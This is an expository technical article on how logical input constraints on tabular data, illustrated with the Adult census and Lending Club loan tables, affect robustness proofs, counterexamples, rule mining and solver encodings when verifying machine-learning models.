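# Logical constraints on tabular inputs in model verification and certification

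## What verification means when some inputs are impossible

Tabular models take one row of a table and return a prediction, such as whether a person earns more than a given sum or whether a borrower will repay a loan. The columns are the model's *features*, and a row with one value for each feature is a *record*. Many records are impossible, such as a person with more years of schooling than years of life, or a borrower with more open credit accounts than credit accounts in total. An *input constraint* is a rule that separates the combinations of values that can occur from those that cannot, and a *valid record* satisfies every input constraint. These constraints matter when someone wants to prove something about a model, because a proof covers a set of inputs and someone has to decide which inputs to include.

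### Two tables

Much of the research uses a table called Adult, which Barry Becker extracted from 1994 United States census data, keeping people over 16 who had some income and some working hours. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Adult* (1996) lists 48,842 records with 14 features, including age, education, marital status, sex and weekly hours. The task is to predict whether a person's income exceeds $50,000 a year. Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021), in *Retiring Adult*, traced the records to the Current Population Survey, a monthly survey of American households, and found more than 300 papers on algorithmic fairness that used them. They also argued that the field should stop using Adult. In 1994 an income of $50,000 was at the 76th percentile overall and the 89th for women, so a model can score well on women by predicting a low income for nearly all of them. Their replacement tables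 come from newer surveys and contain millions of records.

The columns matter more than the income threshold for the study of input constraints, and several of them overlap. Adult stores education twice, as a label and as a number from 1 to 16 (9 for a high-school graduate, 14 for a holder of a master's degree). There are 16 labels, and *Synthesis Without Training* (2026) confirms that each goes with exactly one number, so 240 of the 256 label-number pairs are impossible. The "relationship" column gives a person's place in the household as Wife, Husband, Own-child, Other-relative, Not-in-family or Unmarried, and is plainly connected to the columns for sex and marital status.

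The other table comes from Lending Club, an American company that arranged loans online. Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *TabularBench*, prepared a version of it for testing credit models. The raw file has 151 columns. They dropped the columns with too many gaps and those that nobody could know at the time of the loan request, and arrived at 47 inputs for about 1.2 million loans. The model has to predict whether the borrower will pay in full or the lender will write the loan off, which happened to one loan in five. The appendix lists ten constraints that relate features to one another, three linear and seven not. (The main text has 28 features and nine constraints. Different ways of counting categories might account for the first gap but not for the second.)

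Neural networks take numbers as input, so the categories in both tables must be encoded as numbers. This is usually done with *one-hot encoding*, which replaces a categorical column with one 0/1 feature per category, exactly one of which is 1. Adult's relationship column becomes six features, which can form 64 patterns, but only six of those patterns are meaningful. The encoding therefore adds an input constraint that the six features sum to 1. Without it, a program will also consider people who are Husband, Own-child and Unmarried at the same time, or who have no relationship value.

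### Verifiers, certificates and attacks

A *verifier* is a program that tries to prove that a model has some property on every input in a stated set. If the property fails, a good verifier returns a *counterexample*, which is an input (or a pair of inputs) that violates the property. A method is *sound* if it never declares a false property proved. It is *complete* if it always ends with a proof or a true counterexample; an incomplete method may give up. A yearly competition for neural network verifiers has run since 2020. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe the latest edition, in which the organisers ran every tool on the same cloud hardware and used one standard format for the networks and another for the properties. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification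 of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report that eight teams took part the year before, on 16 regular and nine extended benchmarks.

A *certificate* guarantees that a model's output stays the same for every input in a stated set around a given record. The set is often a *box*, in which each feature ranges over its own interval, independently of the others. Boxes suit images well because a pixel can get a little brighter regardless of its neighbours, but they suit the Adult dataset badly because some of its features determine others. For example, if a box around a high-school graduate's record fixes the education label and lets every number change by up to 2, the education number ranges from 7 to 11, although only 9 is possible with that label.

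An attack, by contrast, only searches for counterexamples. Attacks take little compute and work on nearly any model, but failing to find a counterexample doesn't prove that none exists. The attack in *TabularBench* first follows the model's gradient and then runs a genetic algorithm, and both stages are designed to limit constraint violations. If the result still violates a constraint, Simonetto and colleagues count the attack as a failure and restore the original record. They reason that a lender's monitoring system would probably stop an impossible application before it reached the model.

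### Robustness with and without constraints

The property that most of this work tries to prove is *local robustness*, meaning that small changes to one given record do not change the prediction. Izza and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness*, write it as follows. Let $\mathbb{F}$ be the set of all combinations of feature values, $\kappa$ the model, $\mathbf{v}$ the given record and $\epsilon$ the largest change of interest. The model is locally robust at $\mathbf{v}$ if

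$$\|\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{v}\|_p \le \epsilon \;\Longrightarrow\; \kappa(\mathbf{x}) = \kappa(\mathbf{v}) \qquad \text{for every } \mathbf{x} \text{ in } \mathbb{F}.$$

The bars stand for a distance, and the subscript $p$ selects which one. With $p = \infty$, it is the largest change in any single feature, so the inputs within a given distance form a box. With $p = 0$, it is the number of features that differ, usually called the Hamming distance, which is the natural choice for categorical features.

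Nothing in the formula keeps $\mathbf{x}$ from being absurd. To rule absurd inputs out, one writes the input constraints as a formula $\xi(\mathbf{x})$, true when $\mathbf{x}$ is a valid record and false otherwise, and adds it to the premise:

$$\|\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{v}\|_p \le \epsilon \,\wedge\, \xi(\mathbf{x}) \;\Longrightarrow\; \kappa(\mathbf{x}) = \kappa(\mathbf{v}) \qquad \text{for every } \mathbf{x} \text{ in } \mathbb{F}.$$

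Now the prediction has to stay the same only on valid records near $\mathbf{v}$. What the model does elsewhere is of no consequence.

These are two of the three assumptions about inputs that Izza and Marques-Silva distinguish. The three are that every point of $\mathbb{F}$ counts, that only the points satisfying $\xi$ count, and that the inputs follow a probability distribution, either specified or estimated from data. The third assumption leads to a weaker statement, that the prediction stays the same with a certain confidence over sampled inputs. Izza and Marques-Silva are wary of this assumption because whoever estimates the distribution has seen a negligible fraction of all possible inputs, and because a distribution can make a record very unlikely without making it impossible.

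For most of their paper, they assume that every input is allowed, partly to keep the notation simple and partly because rigorous robustness tools already make this assumption implicitly. They add that, to their knowledge, earlier work on robustness had not dealt with disallowed inputs, although research on formal explanations had. That claim is too broad if attacks count as work on robustness, but it is much more accurate for tools that produce proofs. Simonetto and colleagues cite a 2020 search by Ghamizi and others for attacks on credit scoring that respect constraints.

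Robustness can also be *global*, meaning that the condition holds around every point rather than just around one record. Izza and Marques-Silva prove that a model over real-valued features can have this property only if it gives every input the same prediction. If two points have different predictions, the prediction must change somewhere on the straight line between them, and points on either side of that change can be arbitrarily close together. The same result holds for categorical features if $\epsilon$ allows at least one feature to change. However, the proof assumes that every point on the path between the two inputs is also a valid input, which may not be true under constraints.

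### Missing rules and false rules

Suppose a model reads only two of Adult's columns, sex and relationship, and computes the score

$$s = 3 - 2\,[\text{sex} = \text{Female}] - 2\,[\text{relationship} = \text{Husband}],$$

where each bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if not. It predicts a high income when $s$ is positive. A male husband gets 1, a woman in any other role gets 1, and a man in any other role gets 3. Only one of the twelve combinations comes out low, the female husband, with a score of −1. Nobody has to plant this fault on purpose. The model has two separate penalties, each harmless by itself, and they meet in a single cell of the table where training data would hardly ever have corrected them.

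Without constraints, the model is not locally robust at the record (Male, Husband) when one feature may change, and the verifier returns (Female, Husband) as a counterexample. If female husbands do not exist, this is a *spurious counterexample*, a failure on an invalid record. Adding the rule that a husband is male removes it. The record's five other neighbours all get a high prediction, so the verifier then returns a proof of local robustness.

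Whether to believe the proof depends on the rule. *Repurposing Image Diffusion Models for Adversarial Synthetic Structured Data* (2026), which tests synthetic versions of the Adult dataset, counts every female husband and every male wife as a semantic error. *Rule-adhering synthetic data* (Platzer and Krchova, 2022) uses the same rule as an example but notes that four records in the original table break it. Those records may be clerical errors or real households. If they are real, the verifier has approved a model without checking the kind of record on which it fails. Data alone will not settle such a case because, as Platzer and Krchova point out, a combination that never appears may be impossible or just rare. They worked with a sample of 2,000 records, and a random sample of that size would miss all four exceptions about 85% of the time.

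Leaving out a true constraint and including a false one cause different problems. Let $V$ be the set of records that can really occur and $A$ the set that the verifier's constraints allow. If the constraints are all true but some are missing, $A$ contains all of $V$ plus some impossible records. Any property that holds on all of $A$ also holds on all of $V$, so every proof remains valid, but a counterexample may be an impossible record. A verifier that is sound and complete over every combination of values is therefore still sound when judged on valid records, but no longer complete. If instead a constraint is false, some records in $V$ lie outside $A$. The verifier never checks them, so its proof can be wrong about real people even if every step is correct.

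So for a property of all inputs, it is safe to assume too few constraints but not to assume a false one. The reverse holds for a claim that some input exists, such as a lender's statement to a refused applicant that some change would have won the loan. Another example is the claim that the model above predicts a low income for somebody. A verifier supports this claim by finding a *witness*, a record that makes it true, and without the sex rule it will return the female husband. If no such person can exist, the claim is false, and the verifier accepted it because the rule was missing. An extra, false rule cannot cause this error because it only shrinks the set of records the verifier searches, though it may exclude a real witness.

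| Mistake in the constraints | Property of all inputs | Claim that some input exists |
|---|---|---|
| A true rule is missing | A proof holds; a counterexample may be spurious | A witness may be impossible; a proof that there is none holds |
| A false rule is present | A proof may skip real records; a counterexample is genuine | A witness is genuine; a proof that there is none may be wrong |

Each row supposes that the other mistake is absent. A set of constraints with both faults can go wrong in every cell.

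*Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues, 2022) proves the same pattern for explanations of predictions. Some explanations are claims about all inputs, that a few features settle the outcome whatever values the others take. If such an explanation holds with no rules, it still holds when rules are added. Other explanations are claims that some input exists for which changing certain features changes the outcome. If one of these holds under the rules, it also holds without them. Both results follow because a solver looks for an $\mathbf{x}$ that satisfies a list of conditions together, and each added rule is another condition, which can remove solutions but never add any.

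A cautious analyst who wants a robustness proof would therefore leave out doubtful rules and accept some spurious counterexamples. Checking a counterexample against a rule is quick, but discarding it doesn't prove robustness, because there may be others. To get a proof, the analyst has to add the rule and run the verifier again, and the proof then depends on the doubtful rule.

### Proofs that hold for nobody

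Constraints also create a hazard, because a statement of the form "every record that meets these conditions has this property" is true when no record meets the conditions. Hardware verification engineers have known about this problem since the 1990s. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (Gurfinkel and Chechik, 2010) gives the standard example: "every request is eventually followed by an acknowledgment" holds for any system that never produces a request. The paper quotes researchers at IBM in Haifa, who found that typically 20% of specifications passed this way during the first verification runs of a new hardware design, and that each such pass pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the environment.

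A *vacuous proof* holds only because no valid record meets its conditions. This happens at each of Adult's four exceptions to the rule about husbands and wives if the verifier assumes that rule and only age and weekly hours can vary. Every record within reach then has the same forbidden pair of sex and relationship, so $\xi(\mathbf{x})$ is false throughout and the implication is true. The verifier will therefore certify any model as robust at that exception. Two rules that contradict each other, perhaps because of a typing error, have the same effect across more records.

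The remedy costs one extra query. To prove robustness, a solver looks for an $\mathbf{x}$ that satisfies

$$\xi(\mathbf{x}) \wedge \|\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{v}\|_p \le \epsilon \wedge \kappa(\mathbf{x}) \neq \kappa(\mathbf{v})$$

and reports a proof if there is none. Before trusting the proof, one drops the last condition and asks whether anything satisfies the first two. If nothing does, the model played no part in the result. This is the tabular form of a test that Gurfinkel and Chechik describe, in which one replaces part of a formula with "false" and sees whether the formula still holds.

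The check always passes when $\mathbf{v}$ is itself a valid record, as it normally is, because $\mathbf{v}$ then satisfies both conditions. A better check is whether there is a valid record *other than* $\mathbf{v}$. Consider (Male, Husband) again, where the rule applies and only sex can change. The only alternative is a female husband, which the rule forbids, so every model is "robust to a change of sex" at that record.

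The same thing can happen across a whole table, and then the theorem about global robustness no longer holds. Suppose a table has two sexes and only the roles Husband and Wife, and husbands must be male and wives female. Its two valid records differ in both features, so changing one feature of either record produces a forbidden combination. A model that gives the two records opposite predictions is not constant, yet it is globally robust on valid records at a Hamming distance of 1, because neither record has a valid neighbour to compare it with.

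## Rules in census and lending data, and how they are found

A verifier cannot check its own input constraints, so its proofs are only as reliable as those constraints. For tables like Adult and Lending Club, the constraints come from people who know the subject and write rules down, or from programs that search the table for patterns with few or no exceptions.

### What the rules look like

Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space*, proposed a small language for such rules. A numeric expression is a constant, a feature, a feature's value in the original record, or any combination of these using addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. A rule compares two expressions, requires a feature to take one of several listed values, or joins other rules with "and" or "or". The language needs no separate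 "if A then B", because that means the same as "not A, or B".

Most rules for the two tables take one of six forms.

| Form | Adult | Lending Club |
|---|---|---|
| Type | education number is a whole number | loan term is a whole number of months |
| Range | age ≥ 17 | lowest value seen ≤ feature ≤ highest value seen |
| Immutability | sex = sex in the original record | each of 19 features = its original value |
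| Implication between categories | relationship = Husband → sex = Male | – |
| Linear relation | the six 0/1 relationship features sum to 1 | open accounts ≤ total accounts |
| Nonlinear relation | – | the instalment formula below |

The Lending Club range rules can reject genuine loans because they are based only on the training data. Simonetto and colleagues set aside a random quarter of the loans for testing, then set each feature's limits at its lowest and highest values in the training set. This makes two conditions for each of 47 features, or 94 in all. If only one loan in the whole file has a feature's highest value, there is a one-in-four chance that it is in the test set and breaks the rule.

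An immutability rule restricts how a record may change. A record with a different value for an immutable feature may still be valid, but the borrower can't bring about that change. The 19 immutable features are the ones that Lending Club controls. Checking such a rule requires the original record $\mathbf{v}$ as well as $\mathbf{x}$, so the rule makes sense for local robustness but not for a claim about single records.

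Of Lending Club's ten relations between features, the papers print two. Simonetto, Ghamizi and colleagues (2023), in *Constrained Adaptive Attacks*, give the linear rule about open and total accounts, and the documentation of TabularBench shows how to enter it in code, as `Feature("open_acc") <= Feature("total_acc")`. The nonlinear one appears in the 2021 paper and links the monthly instalment $I$ to the loan amount $L$, the interest rate $R$ and the term $T$:

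$$I = L\,\frac{R(1+R)^T}{(1+R)^T - 1}.$$

The other eight come with the dataset in the software that Simonetto and colleagues released with *TabularBench*.

With $R$ as a monthly rate and $T$ in months, a loan of \$10,000 over 36 months at 1% a month costs \$332.14 a month. Suppose a verifier raises the loan to \$11,000 and leaves the other three numbers unchanged. No such loan exists, because its instalment would have to be \$365.36. The rule needs a tolerance, because the formula returns 332.1431 where a lender's file would have 332.14, and a program that tests for exact equality will reject the genuine loan. The formula also contains a power, which the language above lacks, but one can write a separate case for each loan term on offer.

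Adult has no equally simple rule relating age and education. The education number is a code rather than a count of years, and its maximum is 16, while ages start at 17. The obvious formula, education number ≤ age, therefore always holds within the permitted ranges and excludes nothing. Ruling out a seventeen-year-old with a doctorate requires choosing a minimum age for each of the 16 levels, and any exact choice is a little arbitrary.

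### Why a rule holds

The form of a rule determines how hard it is to encode. How far to trust the rule depends on why it holds.

Some rules follow from what the columns mean. Open accounts are a subset of all accounts, and a person has one entry in the relationship column. Barring errors in the file, no future applicant will break either rule. The instalment formula is an accounting identity that holds because the lender calculates the column that way. It would stop holding if the lender introduced, for example, loans with an interest-free first year.

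Other rules are coding conventions, such as Adult's pairing of education labels with numbers. *CaFA* (Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues, 2025), which presents a system for attacking tabular models, gives another example from a bank's marketing data. The outcome of an earlier campaign is "unknown" for exactly those clients whom the bank did not contact in that campaign. This holds for every client in the file because the bank had to put something in the empty cell. A convention that holds throughout one file may not hold in another.

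Some rules describe only regularities. Another rule for the bank data is that a client whose job is "student" is single and at most 35 years old. It holds for 99.8% of clients, but a married 40-year-old student could open an account.

The rule "husband implies male" rests partly on the meaning of the word and partly on convention, since it depends on survey staff giving the code Husband only to men. Platzer and Krchova report four exceptions in Adult, counting female husbands and male wives together, which is 0.008% of the table. The two-part rule that husbands are male and wives are female therefore does not hold for every record, though few regularities in social data are as strong.

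An analyst can run the verifier twice, once with the rule and once only on the records that the rule forbids. If both runs produce a proof, the rule was not needed. If only the second run fails, the result depends on whether female husbands and male wives exist, and the analyst can ask a person to decide that.

The four exceptions matter even more to a program that mines rules. A program that accepts only rules with no violations will reject the two-part rule because of them, but they make almost no difference if the program tolerates a few violations.

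### Mining with a MaxSAT solver

A MaxSAT solver takes a list of logical conditions, some compulsory and some optional, and looks for a solution that meets all the compulsory ones and as many of the optional ones as possible. Yu and colleagues use such a solver to extract rules, which they then use to shorten explanations of predictions. Their program works as follows:

1. Delete the column that the model is supposed to predict, since the rules should relate inputs to one another.
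2. Pick a feature and one of its values, such as relationship = Husband, and treat "is a husband" as if it were the class to predict.
3. Ask the solver for a short list of conditions on the other features that always goes with this value in the table. No record may contradict the rule, and dropping any condition from the list must break it.
4. Store the rule, forbid the solver to return it again, and ask for another. Stop when none is left or when the program reaches a limit, for instance on running time or rule length.
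5. Repeat for the feature's other values, and then for every other feature.

Step 4 saves a lot of work because the same rule can be written in several ways. "A married man is a husband" excludes the same records as "a married person who is not a husband is a woman" and "a man who is not a husband is not married". A rule with $k$ parts can take $k$ forms, so the program stores it once as a list of alternatives and blocks every form.

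Yu and colleagues searched tables of categories for if-then rules that have no exceptions in the training data. They made 62 tables from 24 public datasets by cutting the numeric columns into four, five or six intervals. They found an average of 2,116 rules per table, or 1,964 with a limit of five parts per rule. Finding the rules took less than 30 seconds for 59 of the 62 tables.

A rule that no record in a table contradicts may still be false if few records meet its conditions. Yu and colleagues illustrate their method with six records from a simplified version of the Adult dataset. Two of the resulting rules are sensible: husbands are married, and so are wives. But a later example in the paper uses the rule that a man who is "Not-in-family" is separated. Only one of the six people is such a man, and he is separated. Any bachelor who lives alone breaks the rule. The same problem occurs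 in larger tables, where it is less obvious. If 30 training records meet a rule's conditions and none contradicts it, the true rate of exceptions among such people could still be almost 10%, at the 95% confidence level.

An exception can also replace one general rule with many narrower ones. Suppose a table contains one female husband, who works in sales. The program can no longer return "husbands are male", but it can return "husbands in professional jobs are male", "husbands in service jobs are male", and so on for any condition that this person doesn't meet. All of these rules are true of the table. Together they nearly restore the original rule, leaving out only people very similar to the known exception.

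The method cannot express arithmetic. Once the program has divided loan amounts and instalments into intervals, it can find that large loans do not go with tiny instalments, but it cannot find the formula that relates the two. It can only approximate the rule that open accounts never exceed total accounts, using crude rules about intervals that miss violations when both numbers fall into the same interval.

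### Mining by elimination

Leslie Valiant's algorithm, from 1984, works the other way round. It begins with every rule that it can state and deletes those that some record contradicts. Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues (2021), in *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints*, applied it to network traffic and phishing websites. Their smallest example has two yes/no features, and it carries over to a table in which the only roles are Husband and Wife. Let $h$ mean "is a husband" and $m$ "is male". Four rules are possible, each requiring at least one of two things:

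$$h \vee m, \qquad h \vee \neg m, \qquad \neg h \vee m, \qquad \neg h \vee \neg m.$$

A record of a female wife violates $h \vee m$, so the algorithm deletes that rule. A record of a male husband violates $\neg h \vee \neg m$, so that rule is deleted too. The two remaining rules, $\neg h \vee m$ ("husbands are male") and $h \vee \neg m$ ("men are husbands"), together mean that the husbands are exactly the men. More records of these two kinds change nothing, but a single record of a female husband deletes $\neg h \vee m$, and no later data can restore it.

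Sheatsley and colleagues extended this to features with many values. Each rule now lists a set of values for every feature, and a record satisfies the rule if at least one of its values is in the corresponding set. A clustering algorithm first sorts the values of continuous features into bins. The main setting, $k$, is the largest number of values a set may contain. They prove that if $k$ is as high as possible, the surviving rules accept only the training records, so the algorithm has just memorised the table. At $k = 1$, the surviving rules are as permissive as possible.

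They chose $k = 1$ to study the least constrained attacker. Ben-Tov and colleagues made the same choice and added that other settings are usually too slow to run. But at $k = 1$ the algorithm cannot express the rule "husbands are male" in Adult. The rule means "relationship is one of the other five values, or sex is Male", which requires a set of five values, but $k = 1$ allows only one. The algorithm instead produces a very long list of odd requirements. Each one describes an imaginary record that real records must match in at least one feature.

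Both papers apply "sound" and "complete" to rule sets, with meanings that differ from those used for verifiers. A rule set is sound if it accepts only valid records, and complete if it accepts every valid record. Sheatsley and colleagues show that Valiant's algorithm, given the full list of possible rules, produces a sound set because it never deletes a true rule. It may also keep false rules that no training record contradicts, and these reject valid new records. False rules are the ones that can make a proof wrong, so a sound verifier needs a rule set that is complete in the papers' sense.

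### Mining denial constraints

A *denial constraint* comes from database research. It lists conditions that one record, or a pair of records, may not meet together. For Adult's education columns one can write

$$\neg\,(\text{label} = \text{label}' \;\wedge\; \text{number} \neq \text{number}'),$$

where the dash marks the second record. No two people may share an education label and differ in education number. This one line covers all 240 impossible pairs without listing any, provided that each label occurs somewhere in the table.

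Ben-Tov and colleagues mine such constraints with an existing program, FastADC. It takes the training data in their original form, without bins, and returns constraints, each with a violation rate of up to 1%. Violations are allowed so that a good rule is not rejected because of a malformed record. The program finds far too many constraints, so they take 10,000 of the shortest and rank them by brevity, support in the data and two measures of violation, with weights that they set by inspecting the results.

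These constraints compare two records, but a verifier or an attack has to judge one new record at a time. Ben-Tov and colleagues therefore use a training record as the second. Trying every training record would turn each constraint into thousands of checks, so they usually keep 5,000 constraints and one companion record for each. With only one companion, a constraint can miss many impossible records. If the companion for the education rule is a high-school graduate, the rule only requires that high-school graduates have number 9. This excludes 15 impossible pairs of education level and number, and allows the other 225 unless another constraint excludes them.

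Denial constraints can compare different columns of one record, so they can state that open accounts do not exceed total accounts. Ben-Tov and colleagues excluded such comparisons to reduce FastADC's running time, and argue that comparing different features rarely makes sense. That may be fair for Adult, but it excludes the only published linear rule for Lending Club. The rule "husbands are male" is also hard to express for pairs of records. Its natural version is "no two people share a relationship and differ in sex", which is false for sons and daughters, who are all coded Own-child. To isolate the husbands, the program has to find other columns that happen to separate them from everyone else.

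If a rule can only compare values within one column, the closest it can get to the instalment formula is that, of two loans with the same rate and term, the larger never has the smaller instalment. This rule would catch the \$11,000 loan with an instalment of \$332.14 if its companion were a genuine \$10,500 loan on the same terms, whose instalment is \$348.75. It wouldn't catch an instalment of \$360, which is also wrong but is higher than \$348.75.

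### How good the mined rules are

Yu and colleagues tested their rules by five-fold cross-validation, checking each fifth of a table in turn against rules mined from the other four. On average, a rule held for 99.08% of the held-out records, and rule length made little difference.

That figure somewhat overstates how reliable the rules are, because a record that doesn't meet a rule's conditions counts as satisfying it. If a rule's conditions apply to 2% of people and its conclusion is wrong for half of them, the rule still scores 99%.

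The bigger problem is that a valid record has to satisfy all the rules at once. With 2,000 rules, each violated by 1% of people, the average person breaks 20, however the violations overlap. If the same 1% of people break every rule, the set excludes only that 1%. If violations are independent, the chance of passing all the rules is $0.99^{2000}$, about two in a billion, so the set excludes almost everyone. Real tables lie somewhere in between, since unusual people tend to break many rules at once. The violation rates of individual rules don't determine how many people the whole set excludes, so that has to be measured directly.

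Ben-Tov and colleagues found that their 5,000 constraints accept 95.4% of held-out records in the phishing data, 88.3% in the bank data and 84.7% in Adult, the census data. The constraints therefore reject about 15% of real people in the census data as impossible, even though each rule had to pass the 1% limit. If violations were independent, 5,000 rules would accept 84.7% of records only if each rule failed for about one person in 30,000.

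For the bank data, they also measured how many impossible records the mined rules detect. They took records that satisfied the mined rules, changed a value to break one of four rules written by experts, and counted how often the changed record also broke a mined rule.

| Rule set for the bank data | Number of rules | Real records accepted | Planted errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valiant's algorithm, $k = 1$ | 51,000 | 99.1% | 7.9% |
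| Denial constraints, small set | 100 | 99.1% | 7.1% |
| Denial constraints, usual set | 5,000 | 88.3% | 75.1% |
| Denial constraints, large set | 3.5 million | 14.4% | 100.0% |

Valiant's 51,000 rules exclude almost no real clients because each rule is easy to satisfy, but for the same reason they miss nine in ten planted errors. The largest set of denial constraints catches every planted error but rejects six in seven real clients. Ben-Tov and colleagues chose a set of 5,000 constraints because it had the highest harmonic mean of the percentage of real clients accepted and the percentage of planted errors caught. That choice is reasonable for testing attacks, where both kinds of mistake distort the result, but poor for a proof of robustness, where rejecting real clients is much worse than missing errors.

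Mined rules exclude people with rare combinations of values, and the model has had the least training data on those people. A verifier that assumes such rules will therefore tend to skip the inputs where the model is most likely to be wrong.

### Rules written by people

The four expert rules for the bank data come from earlier work by Daniel Deutch and Nave Frost, two of the researchers behind *CaFA*. Rounded to the nearest tenth of a percent, three of the rules hold for 100% of clients, and the rule about students holds for 99.8%. Together, the four reject at most about 0.2% of real clients, compared with 11.7% for the mined set. For the phishing data, Ben-Tov and colleagues wrote five rules, such as that a web address has fewer digits than characters. Each holds for at least 99.9% of the sites.

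The drawback is that four rules leave most of the bank's table unconstrained, and nobody knows what share of all impossible clients they exclude. The percentages of planted errors in the table above don't measure that share, because the experiment planted only errors that break one of the four rules. Writing rules also takes time and knowledge of the subject, and works best where a technical standard or a contract specifies which values are allowed. Simonetto and colleagues could write 360 relations for a dataset of network traffic, compared with the ten for Lending Club, because network protocols fix properties such as the maximum size of a packet.

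Experts can also mistake a pattern in the data for a logical constraint. One of the four bank rules requires clients with administrative jobs to have exactly a secondary education. Ben-Tov and colleagues report 100% compliance, but an administrator can have a university degree. The rule about clients whom the bank never contacted also has 100% compliance. Compliance therefore cannot distinguish the two rules, but someone can explain why the second has to hold.

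A program is good at proposing rules that nobody thought of, and Yu and colleagues recommend testing them on held-out data and discarding the inaccurate ones. A person can then look for a reason why each remaining rule can have no exceptions. If there is a good one, the rule can be used in a proof. The other rules are still useful for sorting counterexamples, since a failure on a record that breaks forty regularities is less urgent than a failure on an ordinary applicant.

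## Writing the rules into SAT, SMT and mixed-integer solvers

A solver works only on formulas, so someone has to turn the model, the input constraints and the property into formulas before it can prove anything. The query for local robustness was one example. For other properties the query has the same shape:

$$\text{model}(\mathbf{x}, y) \;\wedge\; \xi(\mathbf{x}) \;\wedge\; \neg\,\text{property}(\mathbf{x}, y),$$

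where $y$ is the model's output for $\mathbf{x}$. Values that satisfy all three parts are a counterexample. If the solver answers "unsatisfiable", no valid record violates the property, and that answer is the proof.

The three parts have to go into one formula. Simonetto and colleagues tried two separate steps instead. They ran an ordinary gradient attack on a Lending Club model, then used the solver Gurobi to search for a nearby input that satisfied the constraints. Gurobi found one for 2.43% of the loans, and the model misclassified none of these repaired loans. On network traffic, it found one every time, but the model again misclassified none.

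### Three kinds of solver

A SAT solver works with variables that are true or false. Its formula is a list of *clauses*, each a set of alternatives, at least one of which must hold. An SMT ("satisfiability modulo theories") solver also allows alternatives about numbers, such as "age ≥ 24". Most verification work uses the linear version of SMT, in which variables may be added together and multiplied by constants but not by each other.

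A mixed-integer program consists of linear inequalities, some variables that must be whole numbers, and usually a quantity to minimise or maximise. The solver starts with a *relaxation*, an easier problem that allows every solution of the original and possibly others. Here it drops the whole-number requirement, so a 0/1 variable such as husband can equal 0.5. It then splits the problem into cases, husband = 0 and husband = 1, and discards any case whose relaxation has no solution. The effort is still exponential in the worst case, but Parmentier and Vidal (2021), in *Optimal Counterfactual Explanations in Tree Ensembles*, cite an estimate that progress in these solvers has cut the effort for a given problem by a factor of $10^{11}$.

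The choice of solver depends mostly on the model. Yu and colleagues use SAT for lists of if-then rules and for neural networks whose weights take only two values. They use SMT for boosted trees, which sum the outputs of many decision trees. Ordinary neural networks, which have real-valued weights, need SMT or mixed-integer programming.

### Translating the rules

Type, range and immutability rules take almost no work to encode, since they only require declaring a variable to be an integer, giving it bounds, or fixing it at its original value. The other forms take a little more. In the table below, $h$, $m$, $f$ and $d$ are 1 for a husband, a married person, a woman and a holder of a doctorate, respectively, and 0 otherwise. The minimum age of 24 for a doctorate is illustrative.

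| Rule | Clause | Linear inequality |
|---|---|---|
| Husbands are married | $\neg h \vee m$ | $h \le m$ |
| Nobody is both a husband and female | $\neg h \vee \neg f$ | $h + f \le 1$ |
| Married men are husbands | $\neg m \vee f \vee h$ | $h \ge m - f$ |
| Holders of a doctorate are at least 24 | $\neg d \vee (\text{age} \ge 24)$ | $\text{age} \ge 24 - 7(1-d)$ |
| Open accounts never exceed total accounts | $\text{open} \le \text{total}$ | $\text{open} \le \text{total}$ |

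The inequality $h \le m$ fails only when $h = 1$ and $m = 0$, which describes an unmarried husband. The first three rows are all derived the same way. Each negated variable $v$ is written as $1 - v$, and the sum of the alternatives must be at least 1. For the second row, this gives $(1-h) + (1-f) \ge 1$, which simplifies to $h + f \le 1$.

The recipe has a compact version for one-hot categories, which Parmentier and Vidal include in a list of rules their method accepts. Adult has three codes for married people, depending on whether the spouse is a civilian, in the armed forces or absent. The rule that husbands and wives are married becomes

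$$\text{Husband} + \text{Wife} \;\le\; \text{civilian spouse} + \text{armed-forces spouse} + \text{absent spouse}.$$

Each side of the inequality is 0 or 1 because a person has one relationship code and one marital status, so it replaces two clauses.

The doctorate rule applies only to people with a doctorate, but a linear inequality can't state a condition directly. The usual method is to add a term that makes the inequality true for everyone else. If $d$ is 1 for people with a doctorate and 0 otherwise, the rule becomes $\text{age} \ge 24 - 7(1 - d)$. When $d = 1$, the added term is zero and age must be at least 24. When $d = 0$, age must be at least 17, which is true of everyone in Adult. Textbooks call the constant, here 7, *big M*.

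If $M$ were 5, everyone without a doctorate would have to be at least 19, and the verifier would skip all the 17- and 18-year-olds. An $M$ that is too small can therefore make a proof wrong by excluding valid inputs. Making $M$ too large keeps the proof sound but slows the solver. With $M = 1000$, the relaxation allows a 17-year-old to have $d = 0.993$, and the solver has to split cases to rule out this fractional value. With $M = 7$, the relaxation already forces a 17-year-old's $d$ to be 0.

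Neural networks enter a mixed-integer program through the same trick. The most common unit, called a ReLU, takes a sum $z$ and outputs $y = \max(0, z)$. If $z$ always lies between $-M$ and $M$, one 0/1 switch $a$ and four inequalities reproduce it exactly:

$$y \ge 0, \qquad y \ge z, \qquad y \le M a, \qquad y \le z + M(1-a).$$

The constraints force $y = z$ when $a = 1$ and $y = 0$ when $a = 0$. A network with 300 such units has up to 300 switches, which usually make the problem much harder to solve than a few input rules about husbands do.

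### Rules about rescaled features

Models rarely take ages in years as input. Simonetto and colleagues, like Parmentier and Vidal, describe their methods for features rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, so a rule written in ordinary units has to be converted.

Suppose a table records actual years of schooling $e$ from 0 to 20 (unlike Adult's education code) and ages $a$ from 17 to 90. The model reads $e' = e/20$ and $a' = (a - 17)/73$. Substituting $e = 20e'$ and $a = 17 + 73a'$ into the rule $e \le a$ gives

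$$20\,e' \;\le\; 17 + 73\,a'.$$

A programmer might mistakenly write $e' \le a'$ instead. This rule excludes a 40-year-old with 16 years of schooling, who has $e' = 0.8$ and $a' \approx 0.32$, because it allows at most six full years of schooling at age 40. A verifier that assumed this rule would skip most adults under 60 and could still report a proof.

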